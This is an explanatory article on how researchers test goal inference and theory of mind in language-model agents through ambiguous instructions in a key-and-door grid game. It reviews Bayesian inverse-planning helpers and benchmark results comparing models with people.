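# Testing theory of mind in LLM agents through goal inference from ambiguous instructions

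## Theory of mind, goals and unclear instructions

Some tests for AI agents require them to infer a person's goal from ambiguous instructions. In each test, a real or simulated person asks an agent for help without fully specifying what to do, and the agent has to work out the rest from the situation. Researchers use these tests to study theory of mind, the capacity to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others. They mostly study systems that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

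In a simple example of an ambiguous instruction, two players share a grid with walls, locked doors and gems. One gem is behind a red door at the western end, and another is behind a red door at the eastern end. A red key lies near each door, and either key opens either door. The first player walks towards the western door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The second player is standing halfway between the keys, and the request doesn't specify which one to get. Most people would presumably fetch the western key, because a player who wanted the eastern gem would have no reason to walk west, and the eastern key would take longer to deliver.

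The parts of this scene have names:

- The *principal* is the player who wants something and gives the instruction.
- The *agent* is the system under test, which has to help.
- The *goal* is the end state the principal wants, here having the western gem. The agent cannot see it.
- A *subgoal* is the part of the goal that the principal asks the agent to do, here getting a key.
- The *trajectory* is the sequence of the principal's actions that the agent observes, here the walk west.
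- The *instruction* is the sentence about the key, and the *response* is whatever the agent then does, including asking a question back.

The keys and gems come from a grid game called Doors, Keys & Gems. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces a helper and tests it in this game. In the paper's main example, which has the same difficulty, the principal asks for "the red key" when the grid has several, and a helper that goes by colour alone may well pick up the wrong one.

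### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Under the usual definition, from Premack and Woodruff (1978), an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor facing a problem and then chose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials when the actor was trying to reach bananas, and she chose the picture of a key when he was struggling to get out of a locked cage.

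Research on children came to rely on a different task. In its classic version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, and four- and five-year-olds often answer correctly that he will look in the cupboard. Maxi's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could predict where he would look just by knowing where the chocolate was. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a correct answer is supposed to show that the child understands that mental states, rather than the state of the world, cause actions. They add that the child also has to follow two characters and remember where the chocolate was at each point, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the child doesn't understand belief.

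In a false-belief test, the child answers a question about a character in a story, and the test ends there. In the red keys example, nobody asks the agent what the principal wants. The agent has to fetch something, and if it fetches the wrong thing, the principal has to wait at the door.

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) introduced two terms for this difference. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict or report another's behaviour or mental state correctly when asked, and *functional theory of mind* is the ability to choose one's own actions to fit that behaviour or mental state. When testing people, testers usually assume that someone who has the first will use it in deciding what to do. Riemer and colleagues argue that this should not be assumed of language models, some of which could predict that an opponent at Rock, Paper, Scissors would play Rock again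 but still spread their own moves about evenly over all three options.

### Why people leave things unsaid

People say "the red key" when there are two partly because saying more takes effort. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the principal prefers short utterances, so they mention a salient part of the plan and leave the listener to infer the rest. An everyday example from the paper is "Can you hold that door?", which could refer to the door the speaker has just walked past or the one ahead, though hardly anyone would hesitate over which is meant.

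The philosopher Paul Grice worked out why this succeeds. Conversation, according to Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, is normally a joint effort, and people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at the stage it has reached. This is the *cooperative principle*. Under it Grice put four groups of rules, which later writers usually call the four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. (Grice had doubts about the second half.)
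- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which means avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice thought that much the same expectations apply to practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

Listeners can use these expectations to infer what a speaker meant from what they said. Suppose a driver by a stranded car says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the answer only gives the garage's location. But it would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. In general, the listener reasons that the speaker is presumably cooperating, that the remark would not be cooperative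 unless the speaker had something further in mind, and that the speaker knows the listener can work this out. Grice called this further meaning an *implicature*, and this way of finding it is *pragmatic inference*. It draws on the words, the context and background knowledge, all of which both sides must share. Grice allowed that several explanations may fit the assumption of cooperation equally well, which leaves the implicature indeterminate between them. An agent faces this indeterminacy when there are two red keys and its principal has not moved yet.

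*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) uses Grice's maxims to classify instructions in the key-and-door game. An *incomplete* instruction breaks the maxim of Quantity by giving too little information, as when the principal needs two blue keys but mentions one. An *ambiguous* instruction breaks the maxim of Manner because it fits two or more actions, as when the principal says "unlock a red door" and there are two identical red doors. An *invalid* instruction, such as a request for a blue key where there is none, breaks the maxim of Quality. An *irrelevant* instruction, such as "Can you dance?", breaks the maxim of Relation.

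For a later test, the same researchers kept only incomplete and ambiguous instructions, because the other two kinds have more to do with deception or conversational breakdown than with inferring a partner's goal. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a principal who walks left, stops beside a red door and asks for the red key. The gem the principal seems to want is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a helpful agent also brings the yellow key, which the principal never mentioned.

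The two kinds are not sharply separated. *Gricean Norms* counts "Can you grab that notebook?" as a breach of Quantity because the speaker has not described the notebook. But the listener has to choose between notebooks, which sounds a lot like ambiguity. "Breach" is also arguably too harsh a word. Grice's first maxim demands only as much information as the purpose requires, so if the walk west has already shown which key the principal needs, "the red key" was enough. The labels describe only the wording of an instruction, while the tests measure whether an agent can infer the missing information from context.

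The two papers also differ on how an agent should respond to an ambiguous instruction. In *Gricean Norms*, it should ask for clarification and offer the principal some options, whereas in *Theory of Mind in Action*, it should infer the goal and act on it. Either response can be right. Asking wastes the principal's time if the trajectory already makes the goal clear, but without that evidence an agent can only guess correctly by luck.

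### From actions back to goals

A trajectory can show which goal someone has only if we assume that people act roughly efficiently towards their goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, take this assumption from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and call it the principle of rationality. Someone who is planning starts from a goal and works out which actions will reach it. In *inverse planning*, an observer uses the principle to work backwards from the actions to the goal that would make them sensible. The walk west is efficient if the principal wants the western gem but a pointless detour if the principal wants the eastern one, so the western gem becomes the more probable goal (Bayes' rule turns this comparison into numbers).

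An observer can judge one goal more probable than another but can't be certain, because people dither and change their minds. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may just be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand that the observer missed, such as posting a letter, and be heading to the next one. Her movements fit all three explanations, so the observer needs prior assumptions about what goals people tend to have and whether those goals include stops along the way. Baker and colleagues built several sets of such assumptions into computer models and compared the models with people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. They concluded that people's inferences about goals in this setting were approximately rational, and that people could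 be flexible about the kind of goal they considered.

Even infants seem to expect agents to act efficiently. In an experiment from *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to approach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path, which suggests that the now pointless jump surprised them.

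How to interpret the infants' behaviour is open to dispute, though, and the dispute matters for every test with keys and doors. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) proposes that one-year-olds relate the action, the end state and the physical obstacles without attributing any mental states. If that is right, an observer can infer a goal from efficient movement without having a theory of mind in Premack and Woodruff's sense. In the maze models of Baker and colleagues, the figure's actions likewise depend on the layout and the goal. The models don't represent its beliefs separately, because the modellers assume that it can see everything. The principal in the red-key scene can also see everything, so an agent could succeed there with a notion of goals but no notion of belief. To test whether an agent can reason about belief, the tester has to make the principal ignorant of something or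 wrong about it.

### A goal or a habit

An agent that runs on a language model does not have to calculate any of this. The experimenter can describe the grid, the trajectory and the instruction in text and ask the model what it would do. Two techniques for writing this text (the *prompt*) are common. In example-based or *few-shot* prompting, the experimenter includes a few solved problems before the new one. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the experimenter gets the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering, often by including such reasoning in the examples. Saad and colleagues combine the two in both of their papers. The combination may well help a model reason about the principal, but it may also simply give the model a pattern to copy, such as checking for a second door behind the first.

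An agent that brings the western key may have worked out which gem the principal wants. Or it may have learned a rule of thumb, "bring the key of that colour nearest to the person who asked," which gives the same answer here without referring to any gem or goal.

Premack and Woodruff had this problem with the chimpanzee Sarah. She may have seen enough reaching and unlocking to complete a familiar sequence without considering what the actor wanted. They conceded that association is enough in highly familiar situations but held that theories are useful in novel ones. They also tried changing the actor. Sarah chose the picture of a good outcome eight times out of eight for a trainer she liked, but only twice out of eight for a man she seemed not to like, so her choices depended on the actor as well as the problem. She also had favourite photographs, which took further tests to control for. In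 another comparison, they tested whether Sarah would credit a small child with less knowledge than an adult. She gave ten right answers out of twelve, but children of about that age turned out to be able to do all six tasks, so the same choice was correct for both and her answers couldn't settle the question. Any test in which one response is correct whatever the principal knows or wants has the same defect.

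More than twenty years later, Call (2001) still described the answer for chimpanzees as elusive, and suggested that they both learn cues and abstract some knowledge from them that carries over to new problems. Language models may do the same.

Riemer and colleagues point out that an agent can predict someone perfectly using a variable that is only correlated with the ones the person is considering, and they see no practical consequence as long as the prediction is good. That seems fair while the correlation holds, but a new floor plan can break it. If a long wall stands between the principal and the nearest red key, so that the key from the far end would arrive sooner, an agent that always chooses the nearest key will choose the wrong one. A correct response may therefore come from a model of the principal's goal or from a learned association between scenes and responses, which leaves the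 question of how to tell them apart.

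## A Bayesian agent that combines words and actions

Knowing what a correct inference would be makes it easier to tell whether an LLM agent has a model of the principal's goal or only a learned association. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worked out such an inference with a helper called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS starts from explicit assumptions about how a principal plans, moves and speaks, and uses them to calculate how probable each goal is given how the principal moved and what they said. The result is only as good as the assumptions, but an experimenter can remove the words or the movements from the input and measure how much worse the helper performs.

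### The grid and the household

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the one-player puzzle Doors, Keys & Gems for two players. In the game that CLIPS plays, there are four gems of different colours, and the principal wants exactly one. The agent can't pick up gems, so it can only help by fetching keys and unlocking doors. A key opens any door of its own colour but disappears after one use, so using it on the wrong door can put a gem out of reach for good. The players can pass keys to each other only when they are side by side. Both see the whole map.

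The second setting is VirtualHome, a simulated house in which the principal lays a table, prepares food or sets out drinks while the agent fetches things. Each scene has six to twelve possible goals, many of which differ only in the number of items needed. In one problem, the principal puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The principal doesn't say how many, but an agent that saw the plates being placed should bring three of each.

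### From a goal to a sentence

Inverse planning infers a goal from behaviour, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first had to specify how a goal produces behaviour. Before anything happens, CLIPS assigns every goal the same probability, which is 0.25 for each of the four gems.

The principal then plans for both players at once, for example, "I'll walk to the western door while you bring the key." This idea comes from research on human cooperation, where people seem to think about what "we" are doing and expect the other person to play their part. It also requires much less computation, because the principal doesn't have to consider what the agent thinks the principal thinks, and so on, which would soon become unmanageable.

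Next, the principal acts, mostly sensibly. For each possible move, CLIPS estimates the total cost of reaching the goal that way, counting steps, waiting and pick-ups. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(−β × cost), so lower-cost moves are more likely, and the *rationality parameter* β sets how much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the principal can only step west, for a total cost of 10, or east, for a total cost of 12. If β is 1, they step west 88% of the time. They do so 56% of the time, close to chance, if β is one eighth, the lowest value that CLIPS considers, and practically always if β is 32, the highest.

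β is unknown for each principal, so CLIPS tries 33 values and weights each by how well it explains the principal's walk so far. If the principal moves indecisively, the low values gain weight, and the direction of the walk becomes weaker evidence about the goal.

Finally, the principal may say something. CLIPS runs the plan forward and keeps only the actions that people would be likely to mention, which in the grid are picking up a key, handing it over and unlocking a door. Each way of choosing up to three of these actions becomes a *command*, a formula that amounts to "you hand me a key, and the key is red." The command can be ambiguous because it doesn't specify which red key the plan uses, so plans for two different gems can lead to the same command. It can also be incomplete, since the principal may mention only one key when the plan needs two.

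A language model connects the command with English. Its prompt contains 18 examples of commands with matching sentences, followed by the command in question, and CLIPS reads off the probability that the model assigns to the sentence the principal actually said. So although CLIPS contains a language model, that model neither infers the goal nor chooses the action. For the grid, it was Curie, a small OpenAI model with 6.7 billion parameters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted a model without further training on instructions or human preferences, because such training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident. (The whole procedure is a simplified relative of the rational speech act model, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other.)

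### Updating on both kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule turns this account round. Without the details of the plan, it comes to:

P(goal | movements, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(movements | goal) × P(words | goal)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of a goal after the agent accounts for the evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". CLIPS calculates the right side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so the posteriors add up to 1. It can multiply the two kinds of evidence because, in the model, both come from the plan and neither affects the other.

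For an example, take the scene with the two red keys and add a blue door at each end, so that there are four gems behind four doors. The principal walks west and asks for the red key. With invented likelihoods, the calculation looks like this:

| Gem behind the | Prior | Words | Movement | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| western red door | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0600 | 0.69 |
| eastern red door | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
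| western blue door | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0150 | 0.17 |
| eastern blue door | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |

The first 0.4 means that a principal who wanted that gem would say this sentence four times out of ten, so the likelihoods in a column don't have to add up to 1. The two gems behind red doors tie at 0.4 each if the agent uses only the words, and the two western gems tie at about 0.43 each if it uses only the movement. Only the gem behind the western red door fits both. A test of goal inference needs problems like this one, because an agent that uses only the words or only the movement can do no better than guess between two gems.

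By design, the formula counts the principal's movements but not the agent's own. Suppose two gems are equally probable, and the principal needs the agent to fetch a key for the first but needs no help with the second. The agent would stand still on any given turn with probability 0.1 in a plan for the first gem and 0.9 in a plan for the second. If the agent treated its own waiting as evidence, then after waiting for two turns it would give the first gem a probability of about 0.01 and have even less reason to fetch the key.

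That inference goes wrong because the agent stood still for its own reasons, such as not yet knowing what to do, so its standing still carries no information about the principal's plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the *do-operator* from Judea Pearl's work on causality, which cuts the link between an action and its usual causes. Some earlier models of cooperation had left the link in place. An outside observer, however, is right to count both players' movements. The earlier model of Ying and colleagues observes from outside, and its inferences about the team's goal correlated with people's at 0.96. Instructions also made its inferences faster and less uncertain than movements alone did.

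### Acting before the goal is clear

For each available action, CLIPS calculates the cost of reaching each possible goal if it took that action, then averages these costs, weighted by the posterior probability of each goal. It takes the action with the lowest average cost rather than simply pursuing the most probable goal.

Suppose the principal is equally likely to want either of two gems, and the agent can unlock one of two doors. Unlocking the first door leaves a cost of 5 for either gem. Unlocking the second leaves a cost of 3 for one gem and 11 for the other, an average of 7, so the agent should unlock the first. The second door becomes the better choice only when the probability of the gem with the cost of 3 rises above 0.75.

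In one grid problem of this kind, the principal asks for "a red door", there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. A tester can't conclude from this that the agent has settled on a gem. In the example with invented costs, an agent opens the same door whether it gives the gems equal probabilities or 0.7 and 0.3. In another grid problem, the principal asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one. Three gems on the left remain plausible, and CLIPS picks up the yellow key on the left without choosing among them. A helpful action therefore doesn't always show that the agent has settled on a goal, so it is awkward to score an agent's goal inference by its actions alone.

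Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a variant that draws one goal at random from the posterior and acts as if it were certain. This was less safe because it sometimes made another likely gem unreachable. But in the one grid problem where CLIPS inferred the goal badly, averaging over the possible goals led it to give the wrong help, while the random variant sometimes gave the right help.

Neither version asks questions. CLIPS evaluates actions as though the agent will know the goal from the next step onwards, so its calculations never favour using a turn to find out the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that later versions should be able to plan clarifying questions.

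### How CLIPS and people did

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the grid and 25 for the household. The instruction is ambiguous in some grid problems and incomplete in others. Sometimes the principal also says what they are doing themselves, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" The principal's movements and instruction together identify the goal in some problems, but leave several gems possible in others, even for a perfect reasoner. The principal speaks only once in each grid problem, because a second instruction would have made the goal obvious, but more than once in ten of the household problems.

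For the grid, 100 people in the United States each worked through 15 problems, which gave 50 answers per problem. They watched an animation of the walk and saw the instruction at the end. They then ticked every gem they thought the principal might want and every key or door the robot should deal with. Ticking more gems reduced the bonus for including the right one, which discouraged guessing widely.

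The researchers compared CLIPS with versions of itself that used only the words or only the movements. They also built a *literal listener*, which works out what the sentence asks for but ignores the goal and the movements. Its naive version picks at random among the keys or doors that fit the request, and its efficient version fulfils the request with the least effort. Finally, they tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images.

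In the table, *precision* is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct ones that the person or system chose. The last two columns give correlations with the average human answers about the goal and about how to help.

| | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Correlation, goal | Correlation, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
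| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | – | 0.47 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With four gems, blind guessing gives the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the movements alone (0.31) gave CLIPS very little information. With the words alone, the probability was 0.55, and CLIPS already chose the right help most of the time. The sentence evidently carries more of the information in these problems than in the worked example above. The words-only version also has the map and the principal's position when they speak, which may reveal some of what the walk would have shown. Still, adding the walk raised the probability of the true goal to 0.74, so combining words and movements helps in many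 of the problems.

The efficient literal listener comes close to following a "nearest key of that colour" rule. About a third of what it chose was wrong, and it missed nearly half of what it should have done. Some of the misses come from incomplete instructions, where it fetches the one key the principal mentioned and stops. A simple distance rule therefore can't explain a score like CLIPS's on these grids. A more sophisticated rule might, such as choosing the key nearest to where the principal is heading, but the comparison doesn't include one.

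On paper, CLIPS was better than people at identifying the goal, but I would not make much of 0.74 against 0.67.

The standard errors are 0.05 and 0.04. People could only tick a gem or leave it blank, so they couldn't show that they thought one gem was twice as likely as another. The difference in choosing help is larger. CLIPS also matched the average human answers more closely than the median participant, whose correlation with that average was 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help. This can happen because averaging over 50 people removes individual mistakes.

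Better inference also saved time. With the weaker versions and the literal listeners, the two players needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps to reach the gem.

The household results follow the same order, but there are no human answers to compare them with. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, against 0.37 for words only and 0.25 for movements only. It brought everything the principal needed and a few things they didn't, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.87. The words-only version had a recall of 0.96 but a precision of 0.59. An agent that doesn't know how many forks the principal wants can avoid bringing too few by bringing too many, which lowers precision but not recall.

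### Assumptions that favour CLIPS

CLIPS goes through every possible goal and command one by one. This works with four gems or twelve table settings, but it stops working when there are many more possibilities, as there would be in a real kitchen. The researchers also specified by hand the possible goals and which actions people would mention.

Other choices fit the problems rather closely. In the grid, CLIPS considers four sets of costs, and in all of them picking up a key costs the principal five times as much as it costs the agent. This helps to explain why a principal would ask for a key they could fetch themselves. For the household, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adjusted the expected range of β to suit the less efficient behaviour in those problems. They also let the principal hand over all the remaining work, even where sharing it would be quicker. Once the agent starts helping, a simulated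 principal finishes each game and follows a joint plan to the true goal whenever the agent cooperates. CLIPS is therefore mostly tested with principals who behave as it assumes, and its posterior is correct only for such principals. A principal who walked west to look around before deciding on a gem would mislead it.

The human answers partly test the assumptions inside CLIPS. The participants knew the rules of the game but not these assumptions, and they still drew much the same conclusions as CLIPS. This supports the assumptions as a description of how people interpret such a principal. It is weaker evidence about how real principals behave, because the researchers wrote the walks and the sentences.

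### From GPT-4V to newer models

The GPT-4V score is now mainly of historical interest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a preview version from November 2023 and gave it one attempt at each problem, with no solved examples. It saw only the last frame of the animation that people watched. (The conference version of the paper gives its recall as 0.26, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later corrected to 0.37.)

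The model's written explanations suggest that much of its difficulty came from misreading the picture. It referred to labels that weren't there and overlooked which gems were behind which doors. In one answer, it inferred from a request for a red key that the principal wanted the red gem. Yet its explanations sensibly treated keys as a way to open doors and doors as a way to reach gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore thought that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the grid. Saad and colleagues later reused these grids to test language models.

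In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 30 two-player grids from an enlarged set. People and models rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.11 for Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash model, 0.36 for GPT-4o, and 0.81 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.73, so o3 agreed with people about as well as this set of ratings can measure.

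The same paper introduces LIRAS, which automates some of the work done by hand in CLIPS. A language model reads a plain description of the game, writes out its rules and possible goals in a formal language, and translates each picture into the same language. Inverse planning then infers the goals. Built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, LIRAS reached a correlation of 0.78 on the two-player grids. When the researchers kept the formal description but had Gemini judge the goals itself, the correlation was 0.53. The small model therefore seems to have struggled separately with getting the scene into usable form and with drawing the inference, although the estimates are rough with only 30 grids.

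o3 did well, but when the researchers asked it to justify its ratings, it made factual mistakes and illogical statements, even where the ratings resembled people's. They also changed the rules of the one-player game while keeping the pictures the same. When a key could open any number of doors, o3's correlation with people was 0.52, down from 0.73 under the ordinary rules, while LIRAS stayed at about 0.75. In one scene, the player walks towards a blue key in the top right. Under the ordinary rules, people thought one gem was the most likely goal. With reusable keys, they thought a second gem was about equally likely, because the same key would now open both doors on the way to it. LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way, but o3 rated the two gems about equally likely under the ordinary rules and favoured the first when keys were reusable. These experiments also only required o3 to report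 a goal, not to choose which key to fetch.

### When the agent mishears

In CLIPS, the agent always receives the exact words. *SIFToM* (Spoken Instruction Following through Theory of Mind; Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to speech that is hard to make out. It first transcribes the speech and has a language model turn the transcript into a request. If the request is possible and the language model gives it a high enough probability, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, SIFToM infers the person's likely goals from what they have been doing, lists the errands they might delegate and weighs each by how well it fits the transcript.

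In a demonstration with a real robot, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal. Because of background noise, the transcript read, "Can you pass the CD box?", though no CD was in sight. The bowl and milk suggested cereal or possibly coffee, and "cereal box" sounds more like "CD box" than "coffee" does, so the robot fetched the cereal. Other systems in the comparison produced a request for a CD, even though their prompt listed the possible objects.

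For a larger test in VirtualHome, the researchers collected 280 spoken instructions from five people and added versions with noise, foreign accents and mispronounced words, for a total of 3,080 recordings. SIFToM identified the right errand in 74% of trials, compared with 80% for human listeners. Google's Gemini Pro reached 70% when given the audio, a description of the person's actions and the list of possible goals. A system that transcribed the speech and passed the text to a language model reached 64%, and one that used the actions without the audio reached 44%. More accurate transcription did not always improve goal inference. With only the audio, Gemini made the fewest transcription errors but identified no more errands than the plain transcription system.

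The mistakes are at least as interesting as the scores, because they give evidence about goal inference that is lost when answers are marked only right or wrong. When people chose the wrong errand, they still picked items the principal was trying to assemble, and often only the number was wrong. The same was true of about 70% of SIFToM's mistakes and fewer than 40% of every other system's. An agent that misses the word but still brings something for the right meal has presumably worked out the meal, since matching sounds alone would not favor such mistakes.

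The October 2025 revision of *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2024) added newer models. With goal inference added, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and came close to human accuracy. At least for these two models, adding an explicit goal-inference step helped more than switching to a larger model, which suggests that neither made full use of the person's actions without it.

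## The Instruction Inference task

CLIPS infers the principal's goal with an explicit planner. In June 2025, Saad and colleagues posted, and later revised, a test of whether a language model can make the same kind of inference from a written prompt. The test, Instruction Inference, uses the game of doors, keys and gems, with 16 grids adapted from the CLIPS experiments. They built 20 scenarios on these grids, each with a walk and a single instruction from a simulated principal. Eight of the instructions are clear, six are incomplete and six are ambiguous.

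The agent, Tomcat, is a language model with a long prompt. It receives the grid as rows of letters, the coordinates of every object, a description of the principal's walk, and the instruction. It must label the instruction as clear or unclear, explain in prose what it will do and why, and list the steps in order, including those it predicts the principal will take afterwards. Nobody carries out the plan, and two annotators score the written response.

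For comparison, 52 students with backgrounds in science and engineering took the agent's role. Each of them did ten scenarios, which makes 520 answers.

### Two of the scenarios

In scenario 1, the principal asks, "Give me a red key for this door?" The grid has four gems: one in the open, one behind a blue door, one behind a yellow door and then a blue one, and one behind two red doors in a row. Each key disappears after one use, so a principal who wants the gem behind the red doors needs two red keys, although the instruction mentions only one. The grid has three red keys, none of them behind a door.

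DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got this wrong with both prompts the researchers tried. It fetched the nearest red key, then wrongly claimed that walls cut off the second. Since it looked for a second key, it had presumably worked out that the principal needed two, so its mistake seems to be about the map rather than the goal.

An agent can solve this scenario without the walk, because only one gem is behind red doors and the word "red" and the map are enough to identify it. The answer is also in the prompt, where the rules of the game use this same grid to illustrate that instructions can leave things out and include the explanation that the principal needs two red keys.

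People found scenario 14 the hardest, and only 56% got it right. The principal asks, "Can you go get the red key?", but there are two red keys. One is behind a locked blue door, and the other is accessible but far away. The principal is walking towards a blue key and hasn't mentioned it, which suggests that the gem they want is behind both a red door and a blue one. The agent should fetch the accessible red key and pass it to the principal. Some participants went for the red key behind the blue door, and others considered only gems behind a single red door.

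Here the principal's walk does matter, because without it an agent has little reason to think that the principal also means to open a blue door. But it matters more for naming the gem than for choosing the key. The red key in the open is presumably the better one to fetch for any gem that requires a red key, so an agent could choose correctly without noticing where the principal was going.

### Scoring the goal, the actions and the plan

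Saad and colleagues use six scores. They distinguish the agent's own *actions* from the *plan*, which also includes what the principal does next:

- *Intent accuracy* is 1 if the response matches the principal's goal and 0 otherwise.
- *Action feasibility* is the share of actions that the agent could carry out in the grid, however inefficiently.
- *Action optimality* is the share of actions that are the best ones.
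- *Plan feasibility* is the same as action feasibility, but for the whole plan.
- *Plan optimality* is 1 if the steps of the plan are in the correct sequence and 0 otherwise.
- *Instruction accuracy* is 1 if the model correctly labels the instruction as clear or unclear. The participants didn't have to do this.

The researchers calculate feasibility by dividing the number of chosen actions the agent could carry out by the number of correct actions plus any wrong or unnecessary ones it added. Leaving out a correct action therefore lowers the score, just as adding an unnecessary one does. Suppose the agent should collect two keys but collects only one of them, along with a third key that nobody needs. The two correct actions and the unnecessary one make a denominator of three. The agent could carry out both actions it chose, so feasibility is 2/3, but only one was correct, so optimality is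 1/3.

Intent accuracy depends partly on how much the agent writes. When the principal said, "I'll get the blue key. Can you pick up a red key?", Google's Gemma-3-27B handed over a red key but didn't say what the principal would do with it. Saad and colleagues count this as a failure to recognise the goal. It may well be one, but an agent that understood the goal but answered briefly would have written much the same thing. Some participants also lost points on their plans because they picked the right key or door but didn't mention the gem.

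In Riemer and colleagues' terms, intent accuracy is closer to literal theory of mind, because the agent reports a goal, and action optimality is closer to functional theory of mind. Having both scores for the same scenarios is therefore useful.

### Walkthroughs and worked examples

Both versions of the prompt explain the game and its rules. The weaker version, which the paper calls the Commonsense Prompt, adds two walkthroughs. Each shows the grid before the walk, after the walk and after the principal has collected the gem, and explains what happened. The participants received the same material but watched animations instead of reading rows of letters.

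The stronger version replaces the walkthroughs with seven worked examples, each containing the principal's moves, the instruction and a complete answer with its reasoning. The examples omit their grids to save space. The prompt also adds four rules: the model must check its answer against the current grid, keep its route short, infer the gem from the principal's movement, the instruction and the grid, and apply theory of mind when inferring it.

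A difference between the two versions could therefore come from the examples, the rules or the missing grids, and the study can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether a model would think to use the walk without being told, since even the weaker prompt explains that the principal's movements reveal what they want. This isn't a problem for someone building an assistant, who can keep any sentence in the prompt that makes the agent more helpful.

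Saad and colleagues settled on seven examples after trying different numbers and finding that more didn't help. If they did this on the 20 test scenarios, the scores with that prompt are probably a little too high, because they chose the prompt that suited those scenarios.

### Results for three models and the participants

All figures are percentages.

| | Intent accuracy | Action feasibility | Action optimality | Plan feasibility | Plan optimality |
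|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, walkthroughs | 50.0 | 78.8 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 85.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, walkthroughs | 60.0 | 86.0 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples | 80.0 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B, walkthroughs | 5.0 | 60.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B, examples | 30.0 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 30.0 |
| People | 80.4 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 71.2 |

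GPT-4o improved on every score with the stronger prompt, and identified the goal in 17 of the 20 scenarios, up from 10. In one of its mistakes with the walkthroughs, it treated "Can you unlock this red door?" as an isolated task, although a blue door also stood between the principal and the gem.

DeepSeek-R1 is a stranger case. With the worked examples it identified the goal in four more scenarios, yet its action optimality stayed at exactly 73.5%. If it had understood the principal better, one would expect it to fetch better keys. The examples may mostly have taught it to write about the gem and the principal's next steps. Or it may have understood more goals and lost the benefit to mistakes about the map, as in scenario 1. (DeepSeek's developers had reported that worked examples consistently make this model worse. Saad and colleagues found no sign of that here.)

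Gemma's scores show how much credit an agent can get for following instructions literally. With the walkthroughs, it identified only one goal out of 20, but about 60% of its actions were feasible and 30% were optimal. Saad and colleagues attribute its weakness to its smaller size. That is plausible, but the three models also differ in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

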